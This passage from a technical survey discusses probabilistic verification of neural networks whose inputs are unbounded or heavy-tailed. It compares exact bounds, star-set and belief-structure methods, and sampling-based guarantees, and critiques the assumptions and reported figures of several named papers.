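*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) computes two curves that enclose the output's distribution function F(y) = P(Y ≤ y). The method starts with ReLU networks, where the output is affine on each linear region. Within a region, the inputs with output at most y form a polytope. If the input density is a polynomial there, its integral over the polytope can be computed exactly. The algorithm cuts the polytope into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), integrates over each with a known formula, and adds up the results. Dependence between neurons that share inputs causes no error, because the algorithm integrates over the input space.

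For other activation functions, such as tanh, the method builds two ReLU networks, one above the original and one below. Interval propagation first gives each neuron a finite range, which the method cuts into segments. On a convex segment, chords lie above the curve and tangents below it, and the reverse holds on a concave segment. These lines form piecewise linear bounds, each of which is a small ReLU network. The upper network uses a neuron's upper bound where its weight is positive and its lower bound where the weight is negative.

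If the upper network's output is at most y, so is the original network's, so the upper network gives a lower bound on F(y). Similarly, the lower network gives an upper bound. A density that isn't polynomial is likewise bounded above and below by constants on small simplices. Both bounds on F converge to F wherever F is continuous.

Every step of this construction needs a bounded input. Without finite ranges, the method cannot cut the neurons into finitely many finite segments, and a nonzero polynomial density has an infinite integral over an infinite region. Kofnov and colleagues therefore assume that the density is zero outside a finite box.

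Kofnov and colleagues state that their guarantee holds provided the inputs fall within the box, so it does not cover unbounded inputs. The abstract describes bounds on the output distribution "over its entire support", which means that the curves are valid at every output value the network can produce from inputs in the box.

The experiments nevertheless use Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture inputs, and the preprint describes no truncation. For the Diabetes data, the experimenters added normal noise to one feature of each of 73 patients. For the Iris and Wine data, they deleted 25% or 50% of the test data, filled the gaps with 50 imputed observations and used Gaussian mixtures for the uncertain values. The table shows the average distance between the upper and lower curves.

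| Data | 1 random input | 2 random inputs | 3 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.013 | – | – |
| Iris, 25% deleted | 0.010 | 0.012 | – |
| Iris, 50% deleted | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.069 |
| Wine, 25% deleted | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Wine, 50% deleted | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.066 |

These are narrow bands, though the networks are small, and the narrowest comes from only two test cases.

Kofnov and colleagues also checked how often estimates from other methods fell outside their bounds. On the Diabetes data, estimates from 100 million random samples fell outside the bounds at 7 of 20 grid points on average. Estimates from Piecewise Linear Transformation, an earlier method that approximates the input density with constants, fell outside at 18 of 20. The researchers attribute the random-sampling result to sampling error where F is almost flat and the bounds are extremely tight.

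Another possible explanation is that the experimenters cut off the Gaussian noise at three standard deviations without accounting for the probability outside that range. Their bounds could then be off by up to 0.0027, compared with a standard error of at most 0.00005 for 100 million samples, and a correct estimate would also fall outside them. We cannot tell from the counts alone which explanation is right.

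As with other truncated methods, leaving the density unscaled and adding δ to the upper curve fixes the problem. The lower curve then never reaches 1, which the method already allows.

### Gaussian variables under linear constraints

A verifier that can compute Gaussian probabilities of polyhedra directly doesn't need a polynomial approximation for a density with Gaussian tails. The ProbStar method, which served as a baseline for the regression-tree verifier, does this with star sets. A star set contains all points c + Vα whose coefficients α satisfy Cα ≤ d. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) gives the coefficients a multivariate normal distribution, so the set has probability P(Cα ≤ d).

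An affine layer changes only c and V. At a neuron that can be on or off, the algorithm splits the star in two by adding one inequality to each half. For f, the halves are α ≤ 1 and α > 1. Adding the violation inequality to the second half leaves α > 4, and the probability of this set is the answer. The star represents the dependence between neurons exactly because every neuron is a function of the same α.

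*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a ProbStar as an affine map of a truncated Gaussian, which bounds the inputs to a box but leaves open whether the reported probabilities are conditional on that box. A comparison in Goubault and Putot's *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that they are not. Each input range in it extends three standard deviations to either side of the mean. On one aircraft collision-avoidance network, Goubault and Putot's method proves that every input in the box violates the requirement, so the conditional probability of a violation is 1. ProbStar's exact mode gives 0.98924. This equals 0.9973⁴, the probability that four independent normal inputs all lie within three standard deviations of their means, and the requirement leaves four of the five inputs free.

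ProbStar's result is therefore a lower bound on the violation probability under the full Gaussian, and adding δ gives an upper bound. With five inputs, δ is 0.013. For one of the other networks, ProbStar's exact mode gives a violation probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ inside the box, so the probability under the full Gaussian could be about 700 times larger.

The exact algorithm does not need to restrict the inputs to a box. Linear programs can determine whether a neuron can change sign on an unbounded polyhedron, and P(Cα ≤ d) is well defined without finite limits on α. The Gaussian assumption matters only in the last step, which computes this probability. Numerical methods for the same integral also exist for the multivariate t distribution, including its Cauchy case, but are less readily available for independent Cauchy inputs.

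Exact mode is slow because it follows every split. A faster mode discards stars whose probability is below a threshold and adds their total probability to the upper bound. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, this mode cut the time for the network with a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ from 1,424 to 207 seconds, but gave an upper bound of 0.053.

The Gaussian integrals are numerical estimates, and some of the published figures conflict. On the network for which exact mode gave 0.98924, the faster mode's interval was 0.9796 to 0.9800, which excludes that value. In an example by Tran, a network controls a car's distance to the car ahead. The reported probability that this distance becomes unsafe within T steps and stays unsafe for the next five is about 0.019 for T = 20 and 0.012 for T = 30. These figures also conflict, because a longer period cannot lower the probability if everything else is the same.

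### Belief structures

Goubault and Putot avoid numerical integration by dividing each input's distribution into cells. The result is an interval belief structure, a list of weighted intervals that does not specify how the weight is spread within each interval. The probability of an event is at least the total weight of the intervals inside it and at most the total weight of those that intersect it. Intervals may overlap, so the structure can also describe noise whose distribution is only partly known, such as a Gaussian with an uncertain mean.

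With 100 cells of equal probability, the method bounds the violation probability of f between 0.07 and 0.08 for the Cauchy input. The rightmost cell is [31.8, ∞), where every input is a violation, so its infinite width does not loosen the bounds. For the normal input, the bounds are 0 and 0.01 because the rightmost cell starts at 2.33 and contains both safe inputs and violations.

To add two neurons, the method adds every pair of intervals. If the neurons are independent, the weight of a pair is the product of the two weights. If they share inputs, the method uses inequalities that hold under any dependence. With arbitrarily fine cells, these inequalities bound the violation probability of g under the Cauchy input between 0.648 and 0.898. For f split in two, the bounds are 0.045 to 0.156 under the Cauchy input and 1.3 × 10⁻¹² to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ under the normal. The intervals are wide but contain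 the exact values, unlike the results from the product of characteristic functions.

Finer cells cannot narrow these intervals, because the extra width comes from ignoring that both neurons depend on x. Goubault and Putot therefore also propagate each combination of input cells as a zonotope, a set of the form c + Γε in which every coordinate of ε lies between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share the same ε, so the zonotope preserves the dependence between them. This version currently requires independent inputs.

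For the collision-avoidance network on which ProbStar's faster mode gave an upper bound of 0.053, the zonotopes gave 0.020 in 46 seconds. Goubault and Putot chose the number of cells for each input by hand, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Their automatic refinement gave 0.028 in 112 seconds. Both runs had a lower bound of 0, so neither proved that any violation occurs.

These tests used Gaussians on boxes of three standard deviations. Goubault and Putot state that the interval version handles unbounded distributions and that extending the zonotopic version is mostly a matter of implementation. But a zonotope is bounded by definition, so a cell with an infinite side needs another representation, or the verifier must leave its weight undecided.

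### Cells with an infinite side

Cells with an infinite side can hold much of the total probability. If each input's range is divided into 100 cells of equal probability, the two outermost cells hold 2% of that input's probability. With five independent inputs, a combination of cells has at least one infinite side with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With 100 independent inputs, the probability is 87%. These percentages are the same for every continuous distribution with infinite tails on both sides.

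Interval propagation may prove nothing about such combinations, as branch and bound showed on infinite branches.

The verifier can reduce the probability in cells with an infinite side by splitting the outermost cells. Suppose it splits each outermost cell so that 90% of the probability goes into a finite cell, then splits the remaining infinite cell the same way three more times. Each input then has 108 cells instead of 100, and with five inputs, the total probability in cells with an infinite side falls from 9.6% to 0.001%. The number of cells in the full grid grows by less than half.

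This works well for light tails. For the Cauchy distribution, the last finite cell on the right runs from about 31,800 to 318,000, which is so wide that plain intervals give almost no information about g there. Zonotopes and linear bounds are still exact on that cell.

### When the dependence between inputs is uncertain

The weight of a combination of outer cells depends heavily on the joint distribution. A copula describes this dependence separately from the individual distributions. It is a function C that gives the joint distribution function as C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)). For two inputs, the probability that both lie in their top 1% is

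1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + C(0.99, 0.99).

The probability is 0.0001 under independence and 0.0029 under the bivariate Cauchy. If the dependence is unknown, C(0.99, 0.99) can range from 0.98 to 0.99, and the probability from 0 to 0.01.

In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda couple belief structures with a known copula and update the copula after each layer. They bound the probability that one output of a small two-input network reaches 2, given normally distributed inputs on a bounded box.

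| Method | 10 cells per input | 1,000 cells per input |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 0.27 | 0.003 to 0.182 |
| Intervals with a copula | 0 to 0.98 | 0.064 to 0.093 |
| Zonotopes | 0 to 0.1 | 0.066 to 0.067 |

The copula helps only when the cells are small. After a ReLU, much of the probability is at exactly 0, so several copulas fit the same joint distribution. To avoid this ambiguity, the method merges every cell that reaches 0 or below into a single cell, which loses a lot of information when there are few cells.

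*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) extends this to a copula known only to lie between two limits. The weights of the cells become intervals too. To find the smallest possible weight of a combination, the method uses the copula's lower limit wherever the formula adds a term and its upper limit wherever it subtracts one. The resulting bounds hold for every joint distribution that fits the description. The method has no implementation yet, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer.

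The paper doesn't discuss unbounded inputs, and its merging rule handles them poorly. The merged cell runs from 0 to the largest upper end of any cell merged into it. For example, if a neuron receives the difference of two independent inputs, each with 100 cells, the combinations whose difference covers the whole real line have a total weight of only 0.0002. But they stretch the merged cell to [0, ∞), and that cell holds about half of the neuron's probability. Setting these combinations aside before the merge and counting their weight as undecided would reduce the problem.

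Sigmoid and tanh networks avoid the problem. Both activation functions are strictly increasing, so the method merges no cells, and they are bounded, so every infinite interval becomes finite after the first activation.

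## Guarantees from random samples

Running the network on random inputs avoids the difficulties of propagating a distribution. Each run computes the output directly, which accounts for any dependence between neurons, and there are no cells with infinite sides to handle. However, the resulting bounds hold only with a stated confidence.

### Counting violations

Suppose a verifier draws n independent inputs and records a 1 for each violation and a 0 otherwise. The share of ones, p̂, estimates the violation probability p. An input of a trillion counts for no more than an input of 5, so heavy tails cannot distort the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for any variable that stays within an interval of length 1:

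P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The verifier needs n = ln(2/β)/(2ε²) samples, or about 72,500, for an error of at most ε = 0.01 with probability at least 1 − β, where β = 10⁻⁶. This number is the same for all three running inputs and for a network of any size.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when violations are rare. If p were above ln(1/β)/n, the probability of seeing no violations in n samples, (1 − p)ⁿ, would be below β. A sample without violations therefore shows that

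p ≤ ln(1/β)/n with confidence 1 − β.

For 72,500 samples and β = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Under the normal input, about one in ten samples of this size contains no violations for network f. If a sample contains two violations, the exact binomial bound raises the limit only to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

### Estimating an average output

Sample averages are less reliable. Under the Cauchy input, the expected output of f is −∞, but the average of n outputs is always finite, so a single run gives a plausible number even though there is no finite mean to estimate. The average drifts down by about 0.73 each time n grows tenfold, and the spread between runs never shrinks, as with any average of Cauchy draws.

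The output of g stays within an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average as well.

Under the scaled t, the average output of f is finite and its variance is at most 0.5. Chebyshev's inequality requires 5 billion samples for an error of 0.01 at β = 10⁻⁶. A better estimator splits the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. It achieves the same guarantee with 111 blocks of 20,000 samples, about 2.2 million in total, but it still needs a known bound on the variance.

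### SAVER

The toolbox of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, SAVER, applies counting to requirements with several outputs. The user describes the acceptable set by its signed distance function, which is the distance from an output to the edge of the set, with a minus sign for outputs inside. For a ball of radius r around the origin, this is ‖y‖ − r. Each sample then gives a single number S, and the requirement becomes

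P(S ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − Δ.

SAVER also looks for the smallest θ with P(S ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − Δ. This θ is the distance the set has to grow, or can shrink if θ is negative. The samples can come from any simulator, not just a network.

One of its two methods uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which compares the distribution function F of S with the share F̂(t) of samples that are at most t:

P(|F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

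The right side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality, but this bound holds for every t at once. SAVER needs that because it chooses θ using the samples.

The other method, scenario optimization, sets θ to the largest S in the sample. Its guarantee holds with confidence 1 − β if

n ≥ (1/Δ)·(e/(e − 1))·(ln(1/β) + k),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, here 1. This is more than necessary for a single parameter. The largest sample falls short only if all n samples do, so ln(1/β)/Δ samples are enough. With Δ = β = 0.001, that is 6,908 samples instead of 12,510.

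Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues ran three experiments, all with β = 0.001.

| Experiment | Required probability | DKW samples | Scenario samples | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with four Cauchy inputs, output within 20,000 of the origin | 0.999 | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | satisfied |
| MNIST image of a 7 with Gaussian noise, classified as 7 | 0.99 | 38,005 | 1,251 | not satisfied |
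| Aircraft steered by a noisy camera image, within 1 m of the runway centreline | 0.9 | 381 | 126 | not satisfied |

In the Cauchy experiment, DKW reduced the radius from 20,000 to 767, while the scenario method reduced it only to 16,221. The largest of 12,510 heavy-tailed values is usually far above their 99.9th percentile. In the aircraft experiment, the allowed distance had to grow from 1 m to 1.9 m with DKW and to 2.25 m with the scenario method.

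The DKW figures are higher than the inequality proves. SAVER chooses θ so that the share F̂(θ) equals 1 − Δ, but the true probability may be as much as ε lower. In all three experiments ε equals Δ, so the proven probabilities are 0.998, 0.98 and 0.8. Choosing θ so that F̂(θ) = 1 − Δ + ε would correct this, which in these experiments means setting θ to the largest sampled value.

The same problem affects the original radius of 20,000. The probability that an output lies beyond a large radius r falls like 1/r, so about 150 of the 3.8 million outputs should lie beyond 20,000. DKW then gives a lower bound of 0.99896 on the probability that an output lies within that radius, just short of 0.999. The exact binomial bound would be above 0.9999 for the same count.

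In the MNIST result, the set for the digit 7 is printed with a reversed inequality, which would require 7 to have the lowest score. This is probably a misprint, because the distance formula has the correct sign.

### A truncation box from samples

Samples can also supply the finite box that many sound verifiers need, without any model of the tails. Take the smallest box that contains n independent draws in d dimensions, and consider one more draw. In each coordinate, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it is the largest with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and likewise the smallest. The box has 2d sides, so the new draw falls outside it with probability at most

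2d/(n + 1).

This bounds the expected remainder mass δ, averaged over all the boxes that n draws could produce. The scenario bound with k = 2d gives a confidence statement about one particular box. It applies because the box has the smallest total side length of any box that contains every draw. For one input, 25,020 draws guarantee δ ≤ 0.001 at β = 10⁻⁶. For 100 inputs, guaranteeing δ ≤ 10⁻⁵ at the same β takes 34 million draws.

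The guarantee is the same for every distribution, but the size of the box varies. With 25,020 draws, the right side of the box typically lies near 3.9 for the normal, 17 for the scaled t and 8,000 for the Cauchy. In about one run in ten, the Cauchy box extends more than ten times that far.

If a sound verifier proves the requirement everywhere in the box, violations can occur only outside it. The violation probability is then at most 0.001, with the same confidence as the box, here 1 − 10⁻⁶. Network f passes this test in about 45% of runs under the normal input, when the box ends below 4, and almost never under the heavy-tailed inputs.

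For a single network, running the same 25,020 inputs through it and finding no violations would give a better limit, 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, without a verifier. The box is more useful when there are many networks, because its confidence depends only on the inputs. One box covers every network and requirement for which the verifier's proof succeeds, including a network trained on the same samples. The zero-violation limit doesn't cover such a network, because training could have fitted it to those inputs.

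*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* estimates neuron ranges from samples. With a user-chosen confidence ψ, an estimated range is correct for at least a fraction R of the input region. With unbounded inputs, the bound on the violation probability would have to include the remaining fraction 1 − R, just as it includes δ.

### Rare violations and multilevel splitting

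Plain sampling needs about 100/p draws to estimate a small probability p to within 10% of its value. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives this as 10^(r+2) samples for a probability near 10^(−r). For f, this means 3.2 million draws for the normal, 32,000 for the scaled t and 1,200 for the Cauchy. Heavy tails reduce the number of draws needed because they make violations more common.

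Adaptive multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) apply it to networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They give each input a severity that is at least 0 when the requirement fails; for f this could be −f(x). The algorithm draws N inputs and repeats these steps:

1. Sort the inputs by severity and set a level that the top 10% reach.
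2. Record the share of inputs at or above the level.
3. Discard the rest and refill the sample to N by copying the survivors.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that leaves the input distribution above the level unchanged and rejects moves below the level.

It stops when the level reaches 0, and the estimate is the product of the recorded shares. For f under the normal input, the levels correspond to x = 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4. The estimate is about 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

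If violations are impossible, the level never reaches 0. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A reported zero does not prove that violations are impossible, although any violation the algorithm finds does prove that they exist.

One experiment tested 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated. Splitting found a violation for all 172 in about three seconds each, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes each and missed eight. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling where plain sampling was feasible.

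The algorithm accepts any input distribution, but all of these experiments used uniform inputs on bounded regions. Unbounded inputs can cause problems for the random walk. Among Cauchy draws above a large value x, half lie beyond 2x, so a step length that suits the centre is far too short in the tail. But the algorithm can adapt the step length between levels.

Flat regions of the network are a bigger obstacle. The theory behind splitting assumes that the severity has a continuous distribution, but here it doesn't, because f outputs 3 for every x ≤ 1. Under the scaled t, only 9.1% of inputs exceed 1, so the top 10% includes some inputs from the flat region. The level is then −3, every input reaches it, and the algorithm makes no progress. Keeping only the top 5% solves the problem here.

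Splitting also lacks a simple confidence bound. After the first level, the samples are copies of one another that have moved a limited distance, so they are dependent and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Webb and colleagues judge its accuracy from 30 repeated runs and from comparisons with plain sampling.

### Importance sampling for Gaussian inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which violations are common. Each violating draw x counts as the original density at x divided by the sampling density at x, and every other draw counts as zero. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability, provided that the sampler can reach every violating input.

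For f under the normal input, the most likely violating inputs are those just above 4. A normal sampler with mean 4 and variance 1 puts half of its draws in the violation set. It needs about 450 draws for a 10% error instead of 3.2 million.

A network can fail in several separate regions, and a sampler centred on one of them can miss the others. If a network failed both above 4 and below −4, this sampler would draw an input below −4 about once in 10¹⁵ draws. In practically every run, the estimate would be half the true probability, and its error would appear small.

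*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses mixed-integer programming to find the violating input with the highest density, which it calls a dominating point. The algorithm then excludes the half-space beyond that point and repeats the search until no violating input remains. It samples from a mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point.

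They prove that this sampler is asymptotically optimal. As the output threshold γ rises, the number of samples needed for a fixed relative error grows at most like a power of γ, while for plain sampling it grows exponentially. The theorem requires Gaussian inputs (or a mixture of Gaussians), a piecewise linear network, and an output that has a positive probability of exceeding any given threshold. Network g doesn't meet the last condition because its output is bounded.

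Bai and colleagues' largest test used a classifier with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons, which had 217 dominating points. With 50,000 samples, they obtained tight 95% confidence intervals for the probability that Gaussian noise changes the classifier's answer.

The mixed-integer program needs finite bounds on every neuron's input, so the search is again restricted to a box. This restriction is less serious than in a sound verifier, because if the search misses a dominating point outside the box, the estimator is still correct on average, though its variance may be much larger.

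### Importance sampling with heavy tails

A normal sampler is a poor choice for heavy-tailed inputs. Its density falls much faster than the original density, so the weights grow without limit and the average squared weight is infinite. For f under the Cauchy input, the estimate from the normal sampler with mean 4 is still correct on average. But a million draws seldom include a value above 9, and the typical estimate is about 0.042, little more than half of the true 0.078. The rest of the probability is contributed by extremely rare draws with enormous weights.

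Stretching the input distribution avoids this. If the sampler multiplies each original draw by 4, its tail is at least as heavy as the original's, and the weights in the violation set are at most 0.5 for all three inputs. The table shows how many draws each sampler needs to estimate f's violation probability with a standard error of 10%.

| Input | Plain sampling | Normal sampler with mean 4 | Input stretched by 4 |
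|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3.2 million | 450 | 3,600 |
| Scaled t | 32,000 | infinite variance | 1,100 |
| Standard Cauchy | 1,200 | infinite variance | 320 |

Deo and Murthy develop this idea for several inputs in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers* (2021). To estimate the probability that a loss exceeds u, their method starts from a lower level l, which ordinary samples reach fairly often, and multiplies coordinate i of each sample by

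(u/l)^κᵢ, where κᵢ = log(1 + |xᵢ|)/maxⱼ log(1 + |xⱼ|).

This is the exponent for a ReLU network, whose output grows in proportion to its input. The method multiplies the largest coordinate by the full factor and smaller ones by less. With u/l = 100, the point (10,000, 1) becomes about (1,000,000, 1.4). This suits independent heavy-tailed inputs, where an extreme point usually has one very large coordinate. When both coordinates of a point are large, as is common for correlated Gaussian inputs, the method stretches both.

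Deo and Murthy prove that the method is logarithmically efficient, meaning that for every positive ε, the variance when estimating a probability p is below p^(2−ε) once p is small enough. With plain sampling, the variance is close to p. One theorem covers normal, exponential and Weibull tails, and another covers log-normal and power-law tails. Both theorems also require some regularity in the joint distribution, which the multivariate t has, and a level l that grows much more slowly than u.

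The conditions on the network are stricter. The large losses must lie in one orthant, where every coordinate has a fixed sign, and the loss divided by the distance must have a limit that is positive in some directions. For a ReLU network, this limit comes from the network with its biases removed, so f qualifies but g does not.

The main experiments used Weibull inputs, some of them heavy-tailed, but no power-law inputs. In a route-planning problem with a probability near 10⁻⁶, the method reduced the variance by more than 99.99%. In a model of 3,000 loans whose default risk came from a ReLU network, it estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹.

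Much of the newer work still assumes normal inputs. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) assumes a standard normal distribution and suggests transforming other inputs to it. For a Cauchy input, this transformation is strongly curved, so its composition with the network is no longer piecewise linear and the theorem of Bai and colleagues doesn't apply. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that a heavy-tailed sampler can help locate failures. In a two-dimensional test with three failure regions, a light-tailed sampler missed one region and gave a biased estimate, while a heavy-tailed sampler was more likely to find that region.

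### Sampling only outside a verified box

In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that checking probabilistic properties will require combining sampling with symbolic analysis. Li and colleagues' regression-tree verifier does this by using samples to guide a sound method. A sound method can also guide the sampling.

Linear bound propagation proves that f meets its requirement on [−4, 4], so every violation lies outside this interval. The verifier can sample only from outside it, estimate the share q of violations there, and multiply the estimate by the region's known probability δ. With 72,500 draws, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in the estimate of q to 0.01, and so the error in the violation probability to 0.01δ. The latter bound is 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the normal, 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the scaled t and 0.0016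 for the Cauchy, or 2% of the true value in each case.

Unlike the importance samplers above, this approach guarantees an error bound at a stated confidence from a finite sample. It requires the exact value of δ and a way to sample from the tail, both of which are easy to obtain for independent inputs with known distribution functions. It gains little if the verifier can verify only a small box.

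### When the sampling distribution is wrong

All of these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the samples. If that distribution is a model of sensor noise, more samples make the answer more precise for that model, but they don't show that the model matches the sensor's actual noise.

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 independent sensor readings, none of which violates the requirement on f. The engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the engineer instead fits a standard normal to the readings and draws a billion samples from it, the estimated violation probability will be very close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the real sensor might also give a faulty reading of 10 with probability 1 in 10,000. The true violation probability would then be four times the estimate, and there is a 37% chance that the engineer's data would contain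 no faulty reading.

No statistical test on the same readings can rule this out, because the readings limit only the total probability of the tail beyond the largest observation, not its shape. Any smaller bound on the violation probability needs an assumption about the tail, such as a normal distribution or a power law. Dependent readings are even weaker evidence, since a thousand taken within one second may amount to only a few independent ones.

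An extrapolated tail can also be too heavy. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates the probability that a slope of variable soil fails. A log-normal curve fitted to ordinary samples of the safety factor gave a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻³, 2.7 times the importance-sampling estimate. The curve fitted the bulk of the samples, but its tail was heavier than the real one.

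Sampling software can cut off the tail of a distribution even when the model is correct. For example, a program that uses the standard formula to turn a 32-bit random integer into a Cauchy draw cannot produce a finite value beyond about 1.4 billion. The omitted probability is less than one in a billion, so it matters only for extremely rare violations.
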